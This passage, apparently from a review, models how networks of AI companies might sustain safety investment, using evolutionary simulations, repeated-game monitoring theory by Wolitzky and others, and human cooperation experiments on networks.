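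Each developer runs a separate race against each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Copying follows the pairwise comparison rule, but with strong selection. A developer with total payoff *f*₁ copies a neighbour with total payoff *f*₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(*f*₁ − *f*₂))

If the neighbour earns just 5 more, the developer copies it more than 99 percent of the time, and in short races the gaps are often much larger. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free type and ran the simulation 25 times on each network. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, with as many chances to copy in each generation as there were developers.

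The square lattice changed almost nothing, except that a little safe conduct appeared near the top of the dilemma zone, where the complete network had none. The lattice with eight neighbours gave nearly the same results. This resembles the earlier finding that network structure never helps under pairwise comparison, although that finding assumed weak selection.

In short races, scale-free networks substantially reduced unsafe conduct over much of the dilemma zone, especially when they had many triangles. They helped most when the risk of disaster was high and didn't help when it was low, so part of the dilemma remained.

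In long races, the same networks helped unsafe conduct survive where it benefited the developers as a group, which Cimpeanu and colleagues count as an improvement. Unsafe conduct occasionally also survived where safety would have been better for the group. In one figure caption, they describe a reduction in unsafe conduct in both kinds of race, which fits poorly with their account of long races.

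### Thirty races at once

The race payoffs may explain why hubs matter so much. In the short race, with the risk of disaster at 0.5, a safe hub with 30 rivals earns 152.4 if only two of them are safe. An unsafe developer with two rivals earns at most 151.2, even if both are safe. The hub therefore looks more successful than any of its least connected neighbours, and they copy it.

A safe hub must also compete with unsafe hubs. If all 30 of its rivals become safe, it earns 1,530. An unsafe hub whose 30 rivals have all become unsafe earns about 1,148. At a disaster risk of 0.65, the unsafe hub would earn about 803, but at 0.35 it would earn 1,492, nearly as much as the safe one. This fits the simulations, where uneven networks helped little at low risk.

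These results depend on adding up each developer's payoffs across its links. Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried dividing that total by the number of links, as if every link had a cost. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) examines the same adjustment in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the race game, the adjustment removed most of the gain, leaving results much like those on the lattice and complete network. For some long races, it produced more unwanted unsafe conduct than either network did.

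After the division, the hub with 30 rivals earns at most 51, which it reaches when all its rivals are safe. An unsafe neighbour can earn 75.6 in its race with the hub, so the neighbour has no reason to copy the hub.

Whether to add or divide depends on the business. Adding is closer to the truth if a company can sell one model in thirty markets at little extra cost, since it may then earn far more than a company with two markets. Dividing is closer if the company needs a new team and more computing power for each market.

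### Developers that never give up on safety

Cimpeanu and colleagues next made some developers always act safely, whatever they earned. They started with the best-connected developer and worked down through the top 10 percent. They counted a developer as a hub if it had at least a third as many links as the best-connected one.

| Race | Risk of disaster | Better for the developers together | Effect of committed safe developers |
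|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | Safe conduct | Unsafe conduct fell sharply once the hubs were safe |
| Short | 0.1 | Unsafe conduct | Unsafe conduct fell gradually |
| Long | 0.3 | Safe conduct | One at the largest hub usually made everyone safe |
| Long | 0.1 | Unsafe conduct | A few largely wiped out the unsafe conduct that paid |

Which developers were committed to safety mattered more than how many. In the short race with a risk of 0.5, committing moderately connected developers after the hubs brought a smaller improvement, which soon levelled off. When Cimpeanu and colleagues committed the hubs last, the sharp improvement didn't occur. In a well-mixed population, making 10 percent of all developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

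Raising the payoffs of hubs committed to safety didn't make up for having too few of them. In one test, Cimpeanu and colleagues committed only a tenth of the hubs to safety and added ten million to each one's payoff, so that any neighbour comparing itself with a committed hub would copy it. In another, they gave the committed hubs a bonus for speed. Both brought only slight improvements. A likely reason is that a developer that copies a safe neighbour with a high payoff can later compare itself with a successful unsafe one and switch back.

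In the long race with a risk of 0.1, a complete conversion to safety would lower the developers' joint earnings by about 13 percent, according to the payoff formulas. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge this harm and suggest that conditional strategies might prevent it. Yet they write in their general discussion that committed hubs can bring safety "without sacrificing innovation", which is at best true of short races. A regulator that wanted to rely on hubs would need to know how long the race would last and decide whether the developers' lost earnings were a loss to anyone else.

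### Six firms instead of a thousand

An industry with six main developers is too small to have a meaningfully scale-free network, but it can have a hub. In the six-developer star, suppose everyone is safe, each developer adds up its payoffs from races with its neighbours, and the short race has a disaster risk of 0.5. The hub, A, then earns 255. If D becomes unsafe, D earns 75.6 and A still earns 205.8. D's only neighbour is A, so D will almost certainly become safe again the next time it compares payoffs.

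The star does not protect the group if A itself becomes unsafe. A would earn 378 while the others earn 1.8 each, and they would soon copy it. A's payoff would then fall to 191.25, less than it earned when everyone was safe. But with no safe developer left to copy, they would all stay unsafe.

Committing A to safety prevents this, but it may not make an already unsafe industry safe. If the other five are all unsafe, each earns 75.6 in its race with A, while A earns 9, so they have no reason to copy A. At least two of them must already be safe before A earns more than the unsafe ones. If developers divide their payoffs by their number of links, safety fails in the star even when everyone starts out safe, because D's 75.6 then exceeds A's average of 41 and A copies D.

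In the simulations, a thousand developers with four links each also run about 2,000 separate races, each with its own prize of 10,000. That could describe companies competing in many product markets, where one firm wins in medicine and another in law, but not a contest in which only one developer can be first to build a system that transforms everything. The race among several developers is the better model of that contest, and there each extra competitor makes safe conduct harder to sustain.

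*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races when several advanced AI systems might coexist. It also criticises them for ignoring social pressures, such as users' expectations and regulators' scrutiny, which can affect how developers design their systems and what they disclose.

Cimpeanu and colleagues state that each link represents both competition and imitation. In the earlier copying models, separating the two raised the benefit required for cooperation. The same formula may not hold in the race game, but a hub's influence still depends on whether rivals are willing to copy it.

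### Who pays for a disaster

The most serious obstacle to applying these results to catastrophic risk is that a disaster in this game harms only the unsafe developer. Safety is therefore not a global good, because it protects only the developer that chooses it, and a rival benefits only from facing a slower competitor.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) defends this by arguing that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively. That is reasonable for a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation, but much less so for a catastrophe that ruins every laboratory, as in Gan's model.

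Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also harms the unsafe developer's rival. They found little difference in short races and more unsafe conduct in long ones. The result for short races is only weakly reassuring, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has a payoff of only 1.8 to begin with, and sharing the disaster fully lowers it by just 0.9. In this version, the disaster still doesn't affect developers in other races or anyone outside the industry.

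If a disaster at any developer instead wiped out everyone's earnings, the risk would reduce all expected payoffs by the same proportion, so it could no longer make safe developers look more successful than unsafe ones. Before the shared loss, two unsafe developers would each earn 76.5 a round, while two safe ones would each earn 51. A safe hub with safe followers would therefore earn less than an unsafe hub with unsafe followers, so copying would favour the unsafe hub however likely a disaster was.

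## How repeated dealings deter cuts that only neighbours see

Developers that deal with one another repeatedly can respond to a rival's cut in safety investment by cutting their own. A developer that expects this response may keep investing even if it would free ride in a one-shot game. Making safety conditional on rivals' behaviour achieved little in short AI races, because a developer could lose the whole prize by being slow in one round. It works better when no single period decides the outcome. But developers can respond only to cuts they see, and a developer that benefits from every rival's precautions may be able to observe only two of those rivals.

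### From neighbour to neighbour

Adding a seventh developer, G, makes the setup match an example in Wolitzky's *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*. All seven follow grim trigger, so each stops investing for good once it sees a neighbour fall short.

Suppose the developers stand on a ring and D stops investing in period 0. C and E see this and stop in period 1. B and F can't see D, but they see C and E stop, so they stop in period 2. A and G follow in period 3. The cuts spread without anyone reporting them, because each developer reacts to a cut with one that its own neighbours can see. Economists call this contagion.

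The next table shows how many rivals are still investing in each period after a cut.

| Who cuts | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer on the ring | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| An outer developer in the star | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The hub of the star | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any developer in the complete network | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On all three networks, the cut eventually costs the developer every rival's investment. The networks differ only in how long that takes.

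### How much investment the threat can sustain

Developer *i* pays *x*ᵢ for its own investment and receives a benefit *f*(*x*ⱼ) from the investment of each rival *j*. The good is global, so the developer benefits even from rivals it cannot observe.

By cutting for good, the developer saves *x*ᵢ in every period. It also loses the benefit from each rival, starting after as many periods as there are steps between them. A loss that starts *d* periods from now counts only δ^*d* times as much as one that starts now. Wolitzky proves that the greatest investments the developers can sustain make the saving and the loss equal for all of them:

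*x*ᵢ = Σ δ^(*d*ᵢⱼ) *f*(*x*ⱼ)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the number of steps between *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all of *i*'s rivals. When the network is fixed, no other scheme of rewards and punishments can sustain more investment than grim trigger. The intuition is that each developer will invest more if its rivals do, because it then has more to lose.

Suppose *f*(*x*) = √*x* and δ = 0.5. On the ring, a developer has two rivals at each distance from one to three steps, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The six weights add up to 1.75, so *x* = 1.75√*x*, which gives *x* = 3.06. (Wolitzky prints 3.98 for this ring, but his formula gives a value close to that only for a very long ring.) In the complete network, each of the six rivals has a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to 3 and *x* = 9.

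The best common level for the group is also 9. If everyone invests *x*, each developer ends with 6√*x* − *x*, which is highest at *x* = 9.

| Network | Greatest investment, δ = 0.5 | Payoff per period, δ = 0.5 | Greatest investment, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3.06 | 7.4 | 9.40 |
| Star, outer developer | 3.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Star, hub | 5.6 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Complete network | 9 | 9 | 17.6 |

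With δ at 0.7, even the ring can sustain the optimum, and developers would have no reason to invest more than that. At 0.99, the ring could sustain investment of 34.6 and the complete network 35.3, so the network's structure hardly matters. Nava's survey likewise finds that network structure is usually irrelevant when players interact often enough. Such results, called folk theorems, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each more than it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as possible.

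Greater patience and faster reactions from neighbours both raise δ. If a developer weighs next year at 0.5 and its neighbours take a year to react, δ is 0.5. If they react within six months, δ is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and the ring's greatest investment rises from 3.06 to 9.7. Faster observation could therefore raise investment as much as a large increase in patience.

The formula assumes that all developers are equally patient. If D's discount factor fell to 0.2 in the complete network, perhaps because it was running out of money, by the same reasoning D would invest at most 3.4 and the others at most 8.0. The others would have to accept D's lower investment as part of the agreement. Nava reports that Haag and Lagunoff similarly found that groups with more varied discount factors cooperate less on average.

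Investment on very large rings falls far short of the optimum, because distant developers add almost nothing to the threat. With δ at 0.5, investment on a ring of any size never exceeds 4, while the optimum is 25 for eleven developers and 225 for thirty-one.

### A neighbour with nothing to cut

Wolitzky's result assumes that developers can't detect cuts from their own payoffs while play continues. This is reasonable for precautions against catastrophe. If developers could detect cuts this way, everyone would notice D's cut immediately, and the ring would sustain as much safety investment as the complete network.

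The original proof also contained an error, which Wolitzky corrected in 2014. Suppose three players stand in a line. The players at the ends benefit from each other's investment, but the one in the middle benefits from nobody's, so it never invests. If one end player cuts, the middle player sees it but has no investment of its own to cut, so the other end player never learns of it. Neither end player can deter the other from cutting, so nobody invests.

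The corrected theorem adds a condition that rules this out. For a fixed network, it is enough that whenever *i* benefits from *j*'s investment, every player on a shortest path between them also benefits. A global good meets this condition, and Wolitzky states that all the applications in the original paper remain valid. The example shows that, in an industry, contagion can't pass through an observer that makes no safety investment, so such an observer would have to report what it sees.

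### Why the hub invests more

In the star, the hub can sustain an investment of 5.6 and the outer developers only 3.5, because all six rivals would immediately see a cut by the hub. Wolitzky shows more generally that a more central player sustains at least as much investment as a less central one, whatever the discount factor. One player is more central than another if it has at least as many others within any given distance, those others in turn have at least as many within reach, and so on.

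Not every pair of players can be ranked in this way. In another network, Wolitzky places a single player between two triangles, linked to one corner of each. The middle player invests slightly more than those two corners when δ is 0.5 (3.48 against 3.43), but slightly less when δ is 0.4. The two corners have more immediate neighbours, but the middle player has more players within two steps, which matters more when players are patient.

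The one-shot models give the opposite result. Wolitzky notes that well-connected players in those models tend to contribute less and earn more because they can free ride on more neighbours. Extra links also tend to reduce investment in those models, because the benefit a developer gets through a link replaces its own investment. In the repeated game, a link lets another developer observe its investment, so adding one to the monitoring network never reduces the investment anyone can sustain.

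The hub may resent being observed by so many neighbours. With a global good, it invests more than the outer developers but receives no more benefit, so it earns 5.6 a period while they earn 8.2. If the good is local, the hub still invests the most, but it also benefits from having six neighbours. It invests 2.7 and earns 2.7, while each outer developer invests 0.8 and earns 0.8.

Wolitzky concludes from this that a player sometimes gains by removing a link if the good is global, but never if it is local. Suppose all seven developers can observe one another, δ is 0.5, and A breaks its links with every rival except B. A's sustainable investment falls from 9 to 4.8. B's falls to 7.9 and the others' to 7.4, because they now have less to lose. But A's payoff rises from 9 to 11.6, while B's falls to 7.9 and everyone else's to 8.5. A network that supports high investment may therefore not survive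 if developers can choose what to disclose.

### Prizes and reluctant punishers

A threat deters only if the others would carry it out. Suppose everyone on the ring is investing 3.06 and D cuts. If C kept investing for one more period, it would spend 3.06. That would keep B and A each investing one period longer, which is worth 1.31 to C. So C is better off cutting, as grim trigger requires.

At the greatest sustainable investment, a developer is indifferent between investing and cutting as long as everyone else invests. Once a rival has cut, the developer has less left to protect, so cutting is always better.

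The threat to punish a cut can fail when developers invest less than they could. If δ is 0.7 and everyone on the ring invests 1, continuing to invest for another period costs C 1 and preserves benefits worth 1.19. C would rather overlook D's cut, and if D foresees this, the threat won't deter D. Nava describes this problem as a key concern in the literature, and the usual remedy is a milder punishment that neighbours are willing to start.

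Developers may still need to invest less than the greatest sustainable amount, because a cut can bring gains beyond the money it saves. A developer that skips several months of testing might win a large contract or be first to release a new system. At the maximum, even a tiny gain of this kind makes cutting worthwhile.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.5 and every developer invests 1. A developer that stops investing for good saves 2 in present value but loses benefits worth 3.5 on the ring and 6 in the complete network. The threat that others will stop investing in response therefore deters a developer from cutting for a one-off prize of up to 1.5 on the ring or 4 in the complete network, provided the others carry it out. They would, because a neighbour on the ring that kept investing for another period would spend 1 to preserve benefits worth only 0.75. In the complete network, investing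 for another period would preserve nothing, because everyone else stops anyway.

Changing the level of investment hardly helps. At this discount factor, no level of investment can deter cuts when the prize is above 1.53 in the ring or 4.5 in the complete network. Both limits are less than a developer earns in a single period.

Patience greatly increases the size of the prize for which a cut can be deterred. If δ is 0.9 and everyone invests 4, the ring deters cuts for prizes of up to 58 and the complete network for prizes of up to 68, or about seven and eight periods' earnings respectively. But if a prize takes a developer out of the game, for example by ending its need for its rivals' precautions, the others have nothing to threaten it with.

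### One percent false alarms

In Wolitzky's model, developers see their neighbours' investment perfectly. Suppose instead that each observation independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly showing a cut. Seven developers make 14 observations per period on the ring and 42 in the complete network. The chance of ten periods without a false alarm is 24 percent on the ring and 1.5 percent in the complete network.

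Under grim trigger, one false alarm eventually ends all investment. In the complete network, which sustains the most investment, the extra witnesses strengthen the threat of punishment but also make false alarms more likely. The first false alarm comes on average in about the third period, compared with the eighth on the ring.

This depends on the errors being independent. Rivals who read the same safety report may all misread it in the same way. Suppose each developer's report has a 1 percent chance per period of making everyone who reads it wrongly believe that the developer has cut its investment. The chance of ten periods without a false alarm is then 49 percent on any network. In the complete network, the greatest sustainable investment falls from 9 to 7.8, because future cooperation is worth less when a false alarm may end it.

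A developer that will never invest, whatever the others do, causes a more lasting problem. According to Wolitzky's survey, even a small chance that each player is of this type destroys cooperation in large populations where players can't recognise one another. With only seven developers, each with a 5 percent chance of never investing, there is still a 30 percent chance that at least one will never invest.

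The other developers could tolerate the free rider. In the complete network with δ at 0.5, the six remaining developers can sustain investments of 6.25 each. The free rider would then earn 15 a period, compared with 9 if it also invested. But if developers are known to tolerate those that can't be induced to invest, an ordinary developer has a strong incentive to pretend to be one.

### Starting to invest again

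Punishing for one period and then forgiving is milder than grim trigger, but a single mistake can still set off punishments that never end. Suppose seven developers, A to G, form a ring, and each stops investing in safety for one period whenever it saw a neighbour stop in the previous one. If D stops by mistake in period 0, C and E stop in period 1. In period 2, B and F stop, and so does D, because it saw C and E stop. The punishments continue to spread in this way, and from period 6 onwards all seven developers stop in every period. On a ring of six, half the developers stop in every period from period 2 onwards.

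Nava says this kind of failure occurs when neighbours expect a punishment to end at different times, and he describes two solutions from Cho. If the network contains no loops, developers can agree on when to end the punishment by sending messages to their neighbours. On any network, they can use a public random signal to decide when to resume cooperating.

Suppose that in the complete network δ is 0.5 and, after a cut, nobody invests until a random public signal, which has a 50 percent chance of occurring each period, restarts investment. A breakdown then lasts two periods on average. Using the signal lowers the greatest sustainable investment from 9 to 5.8, but it lowers each developer's payoff while everyone is investing only from 9 to 8.6.

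The draw is well worth having if rivals sometimes misread reports as described above. Grim trigger would sustain 7.8 for about fifteen periods on average, after which it would sustain nothing. With the draw, developers can sustain 5.0 and would invest about 88 percent of the time, indefinitely.

*Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014) shows how cooperation can recover without a public signal. Its players know only their own neighbours, are affected only by them, and must take the same action towards all of them. Grim trigger works badly here. Suppose a hub has six partners and receives 1 a period from each one that cooperates. One partner starts to defect, and the hub now receives −0.5 a period from that partner. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, tolerating the defection is worth 45 to the hub. To punish the defector, the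 hub must also defect on the other five, which yields 7.5 once and nothing afterwards.

Nava and Piccione therefore limit the length of punishments and show that sufficiently patient players can cooperate in every period. When players give the future as much weight as the present, cooperation also returns after any finite run of defections. In each relationship, the two players keep retaliating until both have defected equally often, and these retaliations eventually die out.

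The same principle works on the ring of seven. D cuts once. C and E each cut once in reply and then have no further punishment to give D. B and F reply to C and E, and A and G reply to B and F. In period 4, everyone invests again. By then, D has lost each rival's investment for one period, after a delay equal to that rival's distance from D. This is exactly the loss the original formula requires, so forgiveness doesn't weaken the deterrent, at least for a single cut.

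Under balanced retaliation, a developer answers a neighbour's cuts until both have made the same number. This can correct a mistaken cut, but only if the neighbours agree about what happened. Suppose C wrongly believes that D has cut safety investment, and cuts its own in reply. D thinks C started it and cuts in turn. C now counts two cuts by D and only one of its own, so it cuts again, and the retaliation never ends.

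### Punishing one developer

Grim trigger punishes one unsafe developer by lowering everyone's payoff. In the complete network, every payoff falls from 9 to 0 forever, not counting any harm to the public. Wolitzky acknowledges that these strategies are fragile, especially when investing is sometimes prohibitively expensive. The innocent developers would also have a strong reason to call off the punishment once it had begun.

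When everyone can observe everyone, a much shorter punishment deters just as well. Wolitzky's survey describes "repentance strategies", in which the offender must invest alone for one period before everyone resumes. Suppose δ is 0.5 and everyone has been investing 9. If D cuts once, it earns 18 that period instead of 9. In the next period, it pays 9 and receives nothing, so it earns −9 instead of 9. This loss of 18, weighted by 0.5, cancels the gain of 9. The punishment lasts only one period, although six of the seven developers invest nothing during it.

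A sanction that affects only the offender would avoid even that. In the same example, a penalty of 18 in the following period would be enough to deter a one-period cut. D's neighbours on the ring, C and E, could impose 9 each, perhaps by refusing to share research or warnings with D. Distance would no longer matter, because no one else would need to know about the cut. But if imposing the penalty leaves the punisher worse off, C and E would each rather leave it to the other, so punishment becomes a public good with its own free-rider problem.

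Specialist enforcers could do the punishing instead. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2015) add them to a repeated public goods game. Punishing takes effort, so enforcers do it only if shirking would leave them worse off. If enforcement is effective enough, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that it's best for the enforcers alone to punish an offender, and to do so only once. The rest of the community keeps cooperating, and threatens to stop mainly to make the enforcers do their job. If enforcement is weak, the community has to punish offenders itself.

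A regulator, or a supplier that can withhold computing power, might play this role for AI developers. In the model, as Wolitzky's survey describes it, the condition for relying on enforcers alone is that the offender always loses at least one unit for each unit they spend. A fine could easily meet this condition if the regulator could prove the cut.

Permanent exclusion can be an unreliable sanction because it gives players a motive to hide what they know about offenders. Nava describes a model by Ali and Miller in which pairs of partners meet at times nobody else observes and tell each other who has cheated. As more players are permanently excluded, the remaining ones have less to lose by cheating each other, so a player who knows of many offenders gains more by keeping quiet and cheating its partner too. The players end up no better off than if each pair had relied only on its own threats.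 Temporary exclusion makes honest reporting possible.

### Two witnesses

If neighbours can report what they see, news of a cut no longer has to spread by contagion. On the ring of seven, C and E could announce D's cut as soon as it happened, and everyone could react in the next period. With δ at 0.5, the ring could then sustain 9 instead of 3.06, if the reports were prompt and honest.

Honesty is easier to enforce when each developer has at least two observers. Nava credits Ben-Porath and Kahneman with showing that, if players can make public announcements about those they observe and each player has at least two observers, very patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. When two announcements about the same player conflict, the others know that somebody is lying and can impose a punishment. The ring gives each developer exactly two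 observers, but the star gives the outer developers only one. That observer, the hub, could falsely report a cut or conceal one.

Requiring a second witness also protects against false alarms. If the developers on the ring act only when both of D's neighbours report a cut, and each neighbour is independently wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of ten periods without a false alarm is 99 percent, up from 24 percent when one report is enough. In the complete network, requiring any two of the six observers to agree raises that chance from 1.5 to 90 percent.

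But both witnesses might prefer to keep quiet. Under grim trigger, a report ends all investment at once. If C and E say nothing and simply stop investing, the more distant developers continue for a while, which is worth 15 to each witness when everyone had been investing 9. Under the repentance scheme, an honest report leads to one lean period and then a full recovery, worth 12 to each, so the gain from joint silence shrinks to 3. Nava reports a similar finding by Lippert and Spagnolo. In their model, players have a reason to pass on news of a defection under forgiving strategies but not under permanent punishment.

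If developers can't make public announcements and can only pass messages to their neighbours, the network must stay connected when any one developer drops out, so that nobody can block or distort the news alone. A ring meets this condition, but a star doesn't because its outer members are connected only through the centre. According to Wolitzky's survey, any connected network is enough if players can pass on hard evidence, which an intermediary can't forge. Even honest messages take time to spread, and Nava notes a result by Kinateder that cooperation then depends on the longest distance between any two players, not on how tightly they cluster.

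Reports can even replace direct observation of other developers' conduct. In Laclau's *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2012), players observe only their own payoffs, which depend on their neighbours' actions. On the ring, if A's payoff drops, either B or G must be responsible. C, a neighbour of B but not of G, can help A tell which by reporting whether its own payoff has dropped too.

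Laclau proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain every reasonable outcome, whatever the details of the payoffs, if and only if no two players have the same neighbours (not counting each other). A ring of five or more meets this condition. The star fails it because all the outer players have the same single neighbour, and the complete network fails it because everyone has the same neighbours. When D cuts in the complete network, all six rivals notice the same drop in their payoffs, and none of them can tell who caused it. They can all respond by cutting their own investment, but they can't punish D alone.

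## What people do in network experiments

Some of the theories described so far assume that developers copy successful neighbours, and others assume that developers calculate whether cutting safety investment is worth the consequences. Researchers have tested what people do by having them play a Prisoner's Dilemma or a public goods game with their neighbours on a network, for money, over many rounds. In the usual control, the neighbours change every round. If people cooperate more with fixed neighbours, the network is probably helping.

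### 1,229 students in Aragón

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind, with 1,229 students aged 17 or 18 at 42 Spanish high schools. The researchers placed 625 students on a square grid, where each had four neighbours, and the other 604 on an uneven network, where each had between 2 and 16.

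Every round, each student chose either to cooperate with all neighbours or to defect against all of them. A student earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour by cooperating and 10 by defecting, but earned nothing from a neighbour who defected. A student with four cooperating neighbours therefore earned 28 by cooperating and 40 by defecting.

About 60 percent of the students cooperated at first. The share soon fell to about 40 percent and then declined slowly to about 30 percent over the 51 rounds, following almost the same curve on both networks. The same students then played 59 rounds with changing neighbours and cooperated at these low levels from the start.

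The students' own last action and their neighbours' actions predicted what they did next. Differences in earnings didn't, even though the students could see what their neighbours had earned. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Among those who had just defected, the relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Alongside it, a few students nearly always cooperated and a larger group nearly always defected.

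*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) builds a model from these three types of player. Cooperation in the model settles at the same level in a well-mixed population and on very different networks, because these players don't copy success, which network reciprocity depends on.

The experiment is a weaker test of hubs than it appears. Hubs helped in simulations because their total earnings were large, but the students saw earnings divided by the number of neighbours. Hubs therefore never looked rich, and we can't tell whether the students would have copied a hub that did.

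The control also came second, after the students had already played the game. An earlier experiment in Madrid (*A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, 2018) had a similar weakness. Its 169 students each had eight neighbours, who were fixed at first, then changing, then fixed again. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues avoid this problem in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) by analysing separate groups, 15 with fixed neighbours and 10 with changing ones. Those 400 players also cooperated much less than the theoretical models predict.

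### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They tested values of *b*/*c* above and below *k*, the number of neighbours, which is the threshold for copying in large populations.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings of about eight people. Each student had two neighbours, and *b*/*c* was 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round.

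The second experiment, with 1,163 people online, set both *b*/*c* and *k* to 2, 4 or 6. Sessions had 24 people on average and lasted 15 rounds. When *b*/*c* was greater than *k* and neighbours stayed the same, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. It kept falling when *b*/*c* was not greater than *k*, and it also fell when *b*/*c* was greater than *k* but neighbours changed every round.

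Cooperators formed clusters only on the fixed networks with *b*/*c* above *k*. There, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

These results match the theory less closely than they seem to. The version of the rule for smaller populations requires a ratio of 5.5 for 24 players with four neighbours each, and the experiment's ratio of 6 would not have been enough with 20 or fewer players. More importantly, the theory gives cooperation only a slight advantage, which doesn't explain why most of the Yale students kept cooperating for 50 rounds.

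Rand and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't involve copying. People may be willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it, and when *b*/*c* exceeds *k*, one cooperating neighbour is enough to prevent a loss. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, for example, a cooperator gives up 20 points and gets 60 from each neighbour who cooperates.

Of the laboratory experiments, the first most closely resembles a small industry on a ring, but its payoffs were generous. The local good in the six-developer example has a ratio of 2 with two neighbours, so it belongs with the conditions where cooperation kept falling.

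### Five networks with the same number of neighbours

*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) reports public goods games in which 24 people each had five neighbours in every network tested. Each person chose how much to contribute and shared the proceeds equally with all five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, to a random network in which few of a player's neighbours were connected to each other. The shape of the network had no significant effect on contributions over the ten rounds, although the separate groups should have contributed most if conditional cooperators reinforce one another.

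Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. Those who contributed nothing lowered people's contributions as much as those who contributed everything raised them. The increase reached only the artificial players' direct neighbours.

This is a problem for the contagion that deters cuts in the repeated games, because it relies on everyone who sees a cut responding to it. If seeing a neighbour's cut instead raises a developer's chance of cutting by 15 percentage points, the effect two steps away is only about 2 points (15 percent of 15 percent), and a developer three steps away would hardly respond.

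### What could explain the difference

Rand and colleagues use a general version of *b*/*c* to compare experiments with different payoffs. In the Aragón experiment, a neighbour's cooperation was worth 7 to a cooperator and 10 to a defector, or 8.5 on average. Cooperating cost a player 3 if the neighbour cooperated and nothing if the neighbour defected, or 1.5 on average. The ratio is 8.5/1.5, or 5.67.

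| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 8 | 5.67 | No higher than with changing neighbours |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | Much the same on all five networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.67 | Fell to about 30 percent |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Fell to about 30 percent |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | 6 | Stayed high |
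| Rand and colleagues, online, ratio above *k* | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Levelled off |
| Rand and colleagues, online, other cases | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Kept falling |

The payoff ratio can explain the first two rows, but not Aragón, where it exceeded the number of neighbours on the grid and the average number on the uneven network. Rand and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran only one session on each network, which gives just two independent observations. They also suggest that the high-school students may have experimented more than their own older participants. Experimenting breaks up clusters. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defecting 5 percent of the time when the ratio exceeded *k*, and 14 percent of the time otherwise.

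The temptation to defect may also have mattered. The Aragón students could earn 43 percent more by defecting when all their neighbours cooperated, compared with 20 or 33 percent in the conditions where Rand and colleagues found lasting cooperation. Temptation can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison between *b*/*c* and *k* still predicted cooperation after Rand and colleagues controlled for *b*/*c* itself.

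Researchers have not settled whether people copy success or respond to cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may pay attention to one another's earnings when they can see them, but the Aragón students saw each other's earnings and apparently ignored them. The Aragón results also fit badly with the idea that people cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. No student could earn less than zero in a round, so cooperators never lost by cooperating, yet most students stopped cooperating.

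The evidence for conditional cooperation is stronger than the evidence that people copy successful neighbours. For AI developers, this makes visible restraint by rivals more important than the commercial success of safe firms, but it also means that visible cuts to safety investment may spread. In all these fixed-network games, the benefits of cooperation go only to neighbours, so none of them tests the situation of a developer that sees two rivals but depends on the precautions of five.

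### Dropping a partner

People cooperate more reliably when they can choose their partners. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), participants who could often change their links dropped defectors and sought out cooperators, and cooperation stayed high. Cooperation failed when links could change only rarely. The rule for fixed networks would not have predicted lasting cooperation, because the payoff ratio was 2 and people had 3.25 neighbours on average.

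*Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto, 2022) models an extreme form of partner choice. At each step, one member of a random pair decides whether the two are linked. That member links to a cooperator and cuts any link to a defector. Two cooperators therefore end up permanently linked, and two defectors unlinked. A cooperator and a defector are linked half the time, depending on which of them decided last.

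Suppose six developers follow this rule and never change their behavior, and cooperating costs a developer *c* per link and gives each linked developer *b*. With four cooperators and two defectors, a cooperator averages four links, three of them to other cooperators, and earns 3*b* − 4*c*. A defector averages two links to cooperators and earns 2*b*.

| Cooperators among the six | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
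| *b*/*c* at which cooperators earn more | 3 | 4 | 7 | never |

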